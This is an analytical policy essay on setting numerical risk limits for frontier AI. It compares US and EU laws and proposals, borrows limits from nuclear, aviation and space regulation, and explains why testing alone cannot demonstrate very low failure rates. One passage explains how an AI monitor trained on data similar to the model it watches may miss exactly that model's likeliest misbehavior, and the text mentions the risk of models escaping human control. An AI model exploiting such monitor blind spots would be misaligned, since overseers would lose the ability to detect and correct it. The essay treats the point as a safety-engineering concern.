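Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release and recommend safeguards, but the developer would make the final decision. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would therefore decide what level of risk is "appropriate", limited only by what it could defend in public.

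ARI would let the government define what is adequate. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and a regulator would set minimum standards for those frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. ARI prefers that developers express their thresholds in terms of model behavior or test results. If a safeguard's adequacy were disputed, the developer would have to stop further development or deployment until the dispute was resolved.

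Under ARI's plan, the required level of safety could rise but never fall. This would stop companies from quietly weakening their promises, but requirements could also keep growing, as they did for reactor owners in the 1970s. ARI tries to avoid that by letting the regulator relax a technical rule as long as the public's safety margin does not shrink. To apply this exception, the regulator would have to compare risks. If a developer wanted to remove pathogen data from training and use a weaker filter on the finished model, for example, the regulator would have to estimate the risk under each approach, at least roughly.

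Other bills rely on capability alone. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it deems capable of causing catastrophic harm, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban "superintelligence". WLRN quotes their definition, which includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Officials could enforce that ban without estimating risk, but they would have to decide which tests show that a system matches human performance.

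The table compares the main laws and proposals. None of them is known to limit the probability of harm to a stated figure.

| Law or proposal | Words that set the standard | Harm that counts | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risks must be "acceptable" under the developer's own criteria | Systemic risks | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The developer must comply with its own framework | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Nobody under this law |
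| FRONTIER Act | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; emergency orders need an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Same as SB 53 | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | "Foreseeable, imminent risk" | Same figures, from three listed causes | A federal judge |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Remaining risks "appropriately managed" | Severe risks | The developer |
| ARI's plan | Minimum standards that define adequacy | Severe harms in five areas of risk | Senior federal officials, subject to quick court review |

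### Intervention without published criteria

The federal government has already restricted models without any of these laws. CNA reports that in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act said in July that the Department of Commerce had used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their advanced cyber capabilities. ARI describes such interventions as regular.

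The sponsors' reason is plausible, since a model that finds weaknesses in software could help attackers anywhere. But other developers can't tell from it how capable a model must be before the government steps in, or which safeguards would be enough. Officials might not want to publish every detail, because a precise description of a dangerous capability could help attackers, but they could still publish the type of test they use and the result that triggers a review.

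The administration's public statements make its standard harder to identify. WLRN reports that Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". He has also encouraged "self-policing", and in September he and the heads of major AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on internal and external auditors. A company that took those statements at face value would not expect the government to suspend its model.

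Discretion let the government act before Congress had passed a law, much as "adequate protection" let the AEC respond to new doubts about emergency cooling. But the AEC published the criteria it adopted, and its critics could challenge them. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February, so people may suspect that the suspension in June had little to do with safety. Published criteria could also protect the administration from that suspicion.

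The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this discretion with a procedure. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final order for up to 90 days, which could be renewed only with a new finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A provisional order could last as long as the June suspension did, but Anthropic would know what it had to change.

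The bill is less clear about how serious a risk would justify an order. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is any "foreseeable and material" chance of the listed harms, the secretary could argue that a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing such harm already poses a "present" risk. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean that the harm itself is close. Fathom seems to share this narrower reading, since it wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Which reading prevails could matter more in practice than the 50-death threshold.

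Anthropic's draft would restrict the government further. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other federal agency or officer could suspend one. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, is the only route for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so it might leave agencies free to use export controls for other reasons. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the stricter version after the suspension in June, but a judge would provide an independent check that the suspension seems to have lacked.

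ARI would let senior officials act immediately, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm" to grant the extension. This standard sets no numerical threshold for how likely the harm must be.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan all depend on the safety frameworks that developers write. Most frameworks use capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends a version in which, if a model reaches a set score on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a set level of effectiveness. If the developer can't achieve that level, it should pause.

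For instance, a framework might require a filter that blocks 99.5% of requests for help with a pathogen once a model can guide novices through 60% of the steps. If 2,000 people a year seek such help, about 10 get past the filter. If 1 in 1,000 of those carries out an attack, the model contributes to 0.01 attacks a year. If 20,000 people seek help, the figure rises to 0.1, although the model and the filter still meet the same thresholds. The developer must therefore estimate how many people will seek help before it can calculate how much risk its thresholds allow.

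In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

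The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance, which includes audits and board oversight, but only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk. Companies can copy audit committees from banks, but they have no established method for estimating the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe.

These scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. Scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes largely from an earlier paper by one of the study's authors. The low scores on risk tolerance are more convincing than small differences in the overall ranking, because an outsider can check them by looking for a probability in the documents.

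Companies prefer capability thresholds partly because capabilities are easier to test than risks are to estimate. The study also quotes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on the challenge of preparing for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". These difficulties explain why developers don't rely on a precise risk estimate when deciding whether to release a model, but not why they omit even a rough limit, such as a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. A rough limit would at least show outsiders what the thresholds are meant to achieve.

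Vague thresholds also leave companies free to change their minds. The study found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Several measured their risk relative to that of competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. If five companies in turn each raise the accepted level of risk by 10%, the final level is about 60% above the original.

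Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor the reported terms of Anthropic's draft suggest that leading developers are moving towards probability limits. Even ARI, which is much more critical of self-regulation, prefers thresholds based on what a model does in tests.

Capability thresholds need reliable tests, which are still at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. OpenAI concedes that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure AI systems' progress in improving themselves, one of the capabilities it considers most important to monitor.

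## Choosing a risk limit for advanced AI

A regulator that wanted to replace the word "acceptable" with a maximum probability would have no agreed figure for AI to start from. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators of aviation, shipping, nuclear power and other dangerous industries mainly chose their limits by comparing the risk with risks people already accept, copying a figure from another industry or country, or weighing costs against benefits. A regulator can also consult the public, as the NRC did on its safety goals.

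### Four ways to arrive at a limit

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in its 1992 report on nuclear risk, made comparisons with everyday activities such as driving. Such comparisons assume that people who run a risk have accepted it and would accept an equal risk from another source. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have used AI.

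The Reactor Safety Study put the yearly risk of dying in a car accident at 1 in 4,000. But car accidents kill people a few at a time, and hardly anyone would accept the same yearly chance of AI killing everybody at once.

Regulators most often choose a risk limit by copying an existing one, which probably explains why many of them limit an individual's risk of death to the same 1 in a million a year. They agree much less about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. A British commission accepted 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss agency considers even 1 in a billion unacceptable for tunnels and fixed installations. Anyone who copies a limit for AI therefore has to decide which industry AI resembles, and that choice could change the limit by a factor of 100,000.

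If regulators copy a risk limit from another industry, that industry should also offer benefits comparable to those of advanced AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could compare nuclear power with coal because both produce electricity, but advanced AI has no obvious substitute to compare it with.

Few regulators other than those in shipping have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators took an acceptable ratio of deaths to economic benefit from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. If the limit were one death for every $10 billion of revenue, an AI developer that earned $50 billion a year would be allowed to cause five deaths a year. As Koessler and colleagues point out, revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances, so this limit could be too strict. It could also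 be too loose, because a fraudster's subscription adds as much to revenue as anyone else's.

Some regulators refuse to consider benefits when a risk is above their upper limit. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should still consider benefits when setting that limit. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers weigh benefits every time they assess a model. Weighing benefits only once, in advance, stops a developer from using an optimistic sales forecast to justify a dangerous model, but it also stops the regulator from accepting more risk for a model that turns out to be unusually valuable.

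Asking the public about risk limits assumes that people can make considered judgements about very small probabilities. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year and a 1% chance over a century are almost the same risk, but people may well react differently to them. A panel with several days to work through such examples would probably give more stable answers than a poll. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for panels that bring together different groups with a stake in AI.

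Public consultation can also bring in ideas of fairness that the other methods miss. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for risks to people in schools, hospitals and prisons. A cost-benefit calculation that values every life equally would not justify the stricter limits.

### The nuclear 0.1% rule applied to AI

The NRC's goal for prompt deaths limits the risk to a reactor's neighbors to 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, or 5 in 10 million a year. If Congress applied this limit to the combined risk from all advanced AI for the 340 million people in the United States, permitted deaths would average 340 million × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 170 a year.

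A limit of 170 expected deaths a year would allow AI to cause an average of 3.4 disasters a year that killed 50 people each. If AI could instead kill everyone in a country of 340 million, the chance of that happening would have to be below 1 in 2 million a year. Many people would find the limit far too loose for the smaller disasters, and some would also find it too loose for the largest one.

The same percentage allows far fewer deaths from reactors, because few people live close to one. For 100 reactors with 2,000 neighbors each, it allows about one prompt death a decade. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, since developers sell their services globally. Applied to 8 billion people, the nuclear figure would permit 4,000 deaths a year, equal to 80 disasters that each kill 50 people.

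### Limits that tighten as the death toll rises

The nuclear goal is an individual risk limit, which caps one person's chance of dying. A societal risk limit caps how often a single event may kill a group of people. Regulators often use both, because an individual limit treats 170 separate deaths a year the same as a 1 in 2 million chance each year that the whole population dies.

A societal limit is usually a frequency-severity curve, also called an F/N curve. For each number of deaths on the horizontal axis, the curve shows the highest allowed frequency of events with at least that many deaths. The regulator has to choose where the curve starts and how steeply it falls.

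For example, a regulator might allow AI to contribute to an event with 50 or more deaths once in 100 years. An event with ten times as many deaths must then be ten times rarer on a proportional curve, or 100 times rarer on a steeper one. The table compares both curves with the copied nuclear limit, assuming that all the risk the nuclear limit allows comes from events of one size.

| Deaths in one event | Copied nuclear limit | Proportional curve | Steeper curve |
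|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4 times a year | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |
| 1,000 | Once in 6 years | Once in 2,000 years | Once in 40,000 years |
| 1 million | Once in 5,900 years | Once in 2 million years | Once in 40 billion years |
| 340 million | Once in 2 million years | Once in 680 million years | Once in 4.6 quadrillion years |

The Dutch nuclear regulator uses the steeper kind of limit. It limits accidents with 10 × N deaths to a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N². The yearly chance of an accident with 10 deaths may therefore be at most 1 in 100,000, and that of an accident with 1,000 deaths at most 1 in a billion.

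The case for a steep curve is that a very large disaster does harm beyond the individual deaths. It can destroy the hospitals and governments that would help the survivors, and extinction would prevent all later generations. On the other hand, each victim loses just as much in a small disaster, and a regulator that concentrates on the bottom row of the table could neglect smaller attacks that are frequent enough to kill more people on average.

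Steep curves also produce limits that nobody could check. The universe is about 14 billion years old, so a limit of once in 4.6 quadrillion years has little practical meaning. A regulator could end the curve at, say, 1 million deaths and require specific safeguards against anything worse.

### Dividing a limit among models and developers

Copying a limit also means copying its unit, which may not suit AI. Aviation standards allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If a regulator applied that figure to each hour that one copy of a model runs, the limit would allow a million copies running all year to cause an average of almost nine catastrophes.

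A limit per model is easy to apply at release, but a developer could get a larger total allowance by releasing more models. A limit per developer would prevent this, but total risk would still grow with the number of developers. If each of five developers may create a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster, the industry's combined chance is about 1 in 2,000. Only an industry-wide limit caps the public's total risk, and the regulator then has to divide that limit among developers.

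American space regulators have dealt with a similar problem. They used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and the blast wave. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total risk allowed hardly changed, but a launch company could now accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from toxic gas.

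If an industry-wide limit of 1 in 10,000 were split equally among five AI developers, each would get 1 in 50,000. If a sixth developer entered, each share would fall to 1 in 60,000, and a model that met the old limit might exceed the new one. The regulator could avoid this by reserving part of the industry-wide limit for newcomers. It could also give larger shares to companies with more users, or let companies buy and sell shares, although both would favor companies that are already rich. Foreign developers are harder to include because their models add to the risk whether or not they accept a share.

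If each developer stays within an equal share of the total risk limit, their combined risk stays within the limit even if their risks are related, because the chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never higher than the sum of their separate chances. But each developer's estimate has to account for other companies' models. Suppose one model can design a pathogen and another can explain how to grow it. Each developer might find almost no risk from its own model, although an attacker who used both could succeed.

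The opposite problem arises if two models can each give an attacker everything they need. Koessler and colleagues suggest using the "but-for" test from law, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the model. If the attacker could have used the other model instead, the harm would have happened anyway, so the test would count the attack against neither developer's share. A regulator would need a rule for these cases, such as splitting the risk between the two developers.

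A developer could then divide its share among the components of its own system. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as expected harm over a stated period and sets a "risk budget" for each component. It notes that the risk can change when the data, computing resources or conditions of use change. A developer that connects an approved model to a new tool might therefore exceed its share without changing the model.

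The period that a risk limit covers matters too. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months would fit the business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. An estimate that covers only the first year after release could leave out most of that risk.

A yearly limit can also favor companies that train models more slowly, even if they don't train them more safely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which builds up each month, from the danger of training a more capable one. If every training run carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a company that does one run a year meets a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, but a company that does two exceeds it. After ten runs, each has created a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. Going slower reduces the risk from training only if the company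 uses the extra time to make later runs safer.

### What researchers and campaigners propose

Koessler and colleagues gave the first full treatment of risk limits for frontier AI in 2024. They propose using these limits mainly to help set capability thresholds and the accompanying safeguards. In the earlier pathogen example, a filter that blocks 99.5% of requests allows 0.01 attacks a year. If the limit is 0.001 attacks a year, the filter has to block 99.95% of requests. The company can then test the filter against that figure without making a new risk estimate for each release.

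A common risk limit also lets a company compare different dangers. Without one, people might not notice if the company's threshold for cyberattacks allowed ten times as much expected harm as its threshold for pathogens.

Koessler and colleagues don't want the limit applied automatically. A company could keep a capability threshold that seems too loose if it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. An estimate above the limit could trigger a report to the regulator or extra tests rather than a ban. This flexibility is sensible while estimates are poor, but a company under commercial pressure can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate it dislikes. The regulator would have to judge those reasons, so part of the decision would remain open-ended.

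Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and textbook author, wants far stricter limits. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes 1 in 10 million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and concludes that the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He says current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In testimony that PC Gamer reported, he said the human race would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

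Russell's starting point is much stricter than actual nuclear practice. The American benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and CFG gives a French figure ten times stricter. If he had applied the same ratios to the American benchmark, he would have arrived at 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. But those ratios require extinction to be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, which seems far too little, because a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island may harm hardly anyone. His final figures may therefore be reasonable even though the comparison behind them is weak. The proportional curve in the table gives 1 in 680 million for the loss of the whole US population, which is within his range, but only because of where the curve starts.

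Russell's claim about how far AI exceeds the limit depends on the period over which the risk is spread. A factor of 100,000 to a million implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The same interview quotes industry leaders who put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 25%, but gives no period for these estimates. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If the same risk falls within the next decade, it is about 1 in 100 a year, and the factor is ten times higher.

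Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a similar comparison, noting that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor. That is surely right, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion. Russell's statement about what humanity would accept is also a claim about public opinion, which researchers could test with the kind of panel described above.

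The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed in 2026 that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it. Gan describes the group's worked example, in which three companies develop AI at full speed and the chance of catastrophe over 18 months is 75%. The cap lowers this to about 40%. These figures are the group's judgements, so they illustrate the proposal but do not show that it would work.

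If the three companies contribute equally and independently, a total of 75% means that each has a 37% chance of causing the catastrophe, since 1 − 0.63³ ≈ 0.75. A total of 40% means about 16% each. Even 40% is far above the risks accepted in other industries. Spread over ten years, it is about 5% a year, or five million times Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million. The example illustrates how much a cap could help, assuming that AI development is already extremely dangerous, whereas Russell asks what level of risk would be acceptable.

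A cap has to apply to every company to have its full effect. In Gan's model, each developer gains from arriving first but bears only part of the risk its speed creates. The total risk falls from 75% to 57% if one of three companies slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, and to about 6% if all three do. The size of these effects depends on assumptions about safety research and the value of winning, but the incentive to race is plausible. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

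Other recent proposals vary in how much they rely on probabilities. Abaluck (2026) proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that independent AI forecasting systems get read-only access to developers' code, training runs and research notes. Their forecasts of events such as a biological disaster within 1, 3, 6 or 12 months would trigger regulation. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, tells Anthropic in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that includes mandatory safety thresholds and government power to block unsafe models, but the account in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) mentions no maximum probability.

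A 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues lists questions that anyone setting a limit would have to answer, but proposes no limit itself. One is how to add up a risk of cyberattacks measured in dollars, a risk of pathogens measured in deaths, and a loss of public trust that has no obvious unit. Another is whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. An unacceptable risk of deaths probably should, because a safe record on cyberattacks does not compensate the victims of a pathogen.

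The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin, which developers often leave out. The size of the margin matters as much as the limit. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the regulator thinks estimates could be ten times too low, it should require the developer's estimate to be below 1 in 100,000.

### Objections to a numerical limit

Extinction can dominate any cost-benefit calculation. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. Eliminating a 1 in a million yearly chance of it would then justify spending up to $80 billion a year, and eliminating a 1 in 1,000 chance would justify up to $80 trillion. Counting future generations would raise these figures with no clear limit. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any cost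 of preventing it looks tolerable, however unlikely extinction is.

This is a good reason not to set the limit for extinction risk by cost-benefit analysis alone. A direct limit on probability avoids the problem, because the regulator doesn't have to put a price on humanity each time it assesses a model. It also follows the article's recommendation to make probability central to the decision. The regulator still has to choose the limit, but can do so openly and only once.

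A more serious objection is that nobody has good evidence for the probabilities. The same article describes how physicists working on the atomic bomb in 1942 considered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the energy would escape faster than the reactions could release it, and the first test went ahead three years later. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting whether a model will escape human control. An essay in Breakthrough Journal also questions the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe.

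But a lack of evidence that the risk is high doesn't show that it is low. The physicists did their calculation before the test, and a limit would likewise require an AI developer to show before release that the risk is low enough. A developer might be able to argue that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 a year, but no available evidence could show that it is below 1 in a billion, so a limit that strict would work as a ban until the science improved. Someone who shares Russell's view may welcome a ban, but a legislature that wants one should say so in the law.

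The Breakthrough Journal essay also argues that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if some people survived. A frequency-severity curve addresses this by directly limiting events that kill 1,000 or 1 million people, so a regulator can act on those risks even if experts never agree about extinction.

Some critics also dislike the idea of a law allowing deaths below a set number. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls the company's approach lax. The 50 deaths are only a severity threshold, but this criticism applies more strongly to a probability limit, because the copied nuclear rule would actually permit an average of 170 deaths a year.

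Numerical and open-ended standards both accept some deaths, but a number lets people see how many and object. The criticism that a numerical limit accepts deaths is fair if a developer can treat the limit as permission to stop improving safety. The law would therefore also need a duty like Britain's ALARP, which requires risks to be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable".

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

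Many developers measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how often a harm such as a cyberattack would happen if attackers had no language models, and then how much the models add. This makes sense because criminals attacked computers before AI existed, and a developer shouldn't have to answer for attacks that would have happened anyway. Loss of control over an AI system has no such baseline, so the whole risk is new.

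The limit on added risk should be an absolute amount rather than a percentage increase. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A rule that let every model raise existing risks by 5% would allow the largest increases where the risks are already highest.

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers disagree about which baseline to use. Some compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others compare it with their own previous model or competitors' models. The last two baselines rise each time somebody releases a more dangerous model.

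Suppose that without AI the yearly chance of a major biological attack is 10 in 10,000, and that a standard allows each new model to add up to 1 in 10,000 to the risk from the models already available. After 20 releases the chance could reach 30 in 10,000, triple the original level, even though every model met the standard. If the standard had instead limited the risk added by all models together to 1 in 10,000 above the level without AI, the total could not have exceeded 11 in 10,000.

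*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model by its marginal risk relative to competitors. A reasonable argument for this is that if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, blocking a second one may protect nobody, and the public would lose the blocked model's benefits. But a company using this argument might also count models it expects competitors to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each developer could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

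European transport regulators also require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. This rule keeps risk from rising in an industry whose existing systems are safe, but it gives much less protection in AI, where existing models may be unsafe.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls comparison with every available model a "slippery slope", because many of those models lack sufficient safeguards. It suggests comparing a new model with standard tools such as internet searches. This fixed baseline will become outdated in some ways, since defenses against cyberattacks may improve and pathogens may become easier to make without AI. A regulator can update the baseline for those changes as long as it excludes the risk that earlier AI models added. A developer could still argue that blocking its model would achieve little,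 but the model's risk would count toward the industry's total.

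## What testing can show without an operating record

Once a regulator sets a limit, the developer has to show that its model stays within it. Without an operating record, the most direct way is to run the model many times and count the failures. If there are none, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the others. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

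(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This value is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at that confidence level. Statisticians call the formula the rule of three.

| Limit per trial | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed if one fails | Time for the clean trials, at one a minute |
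|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 5,700 years |

A clean test record rules out high failure rates but can't distinguish between low ones. A model that fails once in 200 trials has a 22% chance of passing 300 in a row, and one that fails once in a million will almost certainly pass them all. The probability that a model meets the limit also depends on how likely it was to be safe before testing, so the 95% confidence level is not that probability.

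### Why engineers gave up on testing alone

Engineers faced this problem earlier with aircraft software. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. On average, engineers would wait more than a million years for a failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

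The two NASA researchers also examined ways to avoid so much testing, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

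Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input about 3 times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the failures were independent.

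An AI developer would face the same difficulty if it used a second model to monitor the first. If the first model misbehaves in 1 task in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those cases, the rate of undetected misbehavior appears to be 1 in a million tasks. But if the two models have similar training data, the monitor may be worst at detecting the kinds of misbehavior that the first model is most likely to produce.

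Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how likely a program is to keep working after a test without failures. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours, the observer would first need to see 19,000 hours without a failure.

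Computers have since become much faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged that engineers could by then simulate very long tests, but warned that this makes doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the results more important. This applies strongly to AI, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If a short test cost one cent, 3 billion of them would cost $30 million, which the largest companies could afford. But if the automatic grader doesn't recognize a new kind of dangerous answer, it will miss that answer however many tests the developer runs.

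### Self-driving cars

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), where Kalra and Paddock estimated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

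A larger fleet would be quicker. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one engineer calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. They would cover 275 million miles in about five months. Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in the same discussion, replies that the original conclusion is still right if accident-free driving is the only evidence. He adds that the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

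The larger fleet also exposes the public to the test, because the cars are on the road before anyone has shown they are safe. A society may accept that risk for cars, since a single crash kills few people and engineers can learn from it, but it can't measure the rate of AI catastrophes by waiting for several to happen.

### Adding evidence from before the test

These calculations use only test results, although engineers usually know something about the system before they test it. A self-driving car, for example, may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can check that system by conventional methods. Bayes' theorem allows them to combine such knowledge with test results. The usual way of doing this requires them to say how likely every possible failure rate is, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of those probabilities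 that nobody can justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference, as used by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, requires only a limited statement of belief from the assessor, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Many sets of beliefs are compatible with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable result.

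With a clean test record, the least favorable beliefs are easy to find. The method assumes that a good system fails at exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst rate the statement allows. It assumes that a bad system fails just above the regulator's limit, where it has the best chance of passing. If the assessor's prior confidence is θ, the good rate is ε and the limit is p, then after n clean trials the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least:

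θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table uses this formula for a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a good rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Confidence in the good rate before testing | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

The rule of three requires 30,000 trials without a failure for the same limit, although its 95% has a different meaning. Starting with 80% prior confidence cuts that number by almost half. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that fairly high prior confidence could make it feasible to test self-driving cars.

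The method can't replace strong prior evidence when the limit is very strict. If the limit is 1 in a billion and the good rate is again ten times lower, an assessor with 80% prior confidence still needs 1.7 billion clean trials. For a few thousand trials to be enough, the assessor would have to be almost 95% confident before the test began, and the test would barely raise that confidence.

An 80% confidence level would be hard to justify for an advanced AI model. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that proved safe over long use. No such history exists for AI catastrophes, and they note that machine learning rules out most established methods of checking a design. Conventional safeguards around the model are a more promising source of confidence, because engineers can verify that a computer has no network connection much more easily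 than they can verify that a model won't misuse one.

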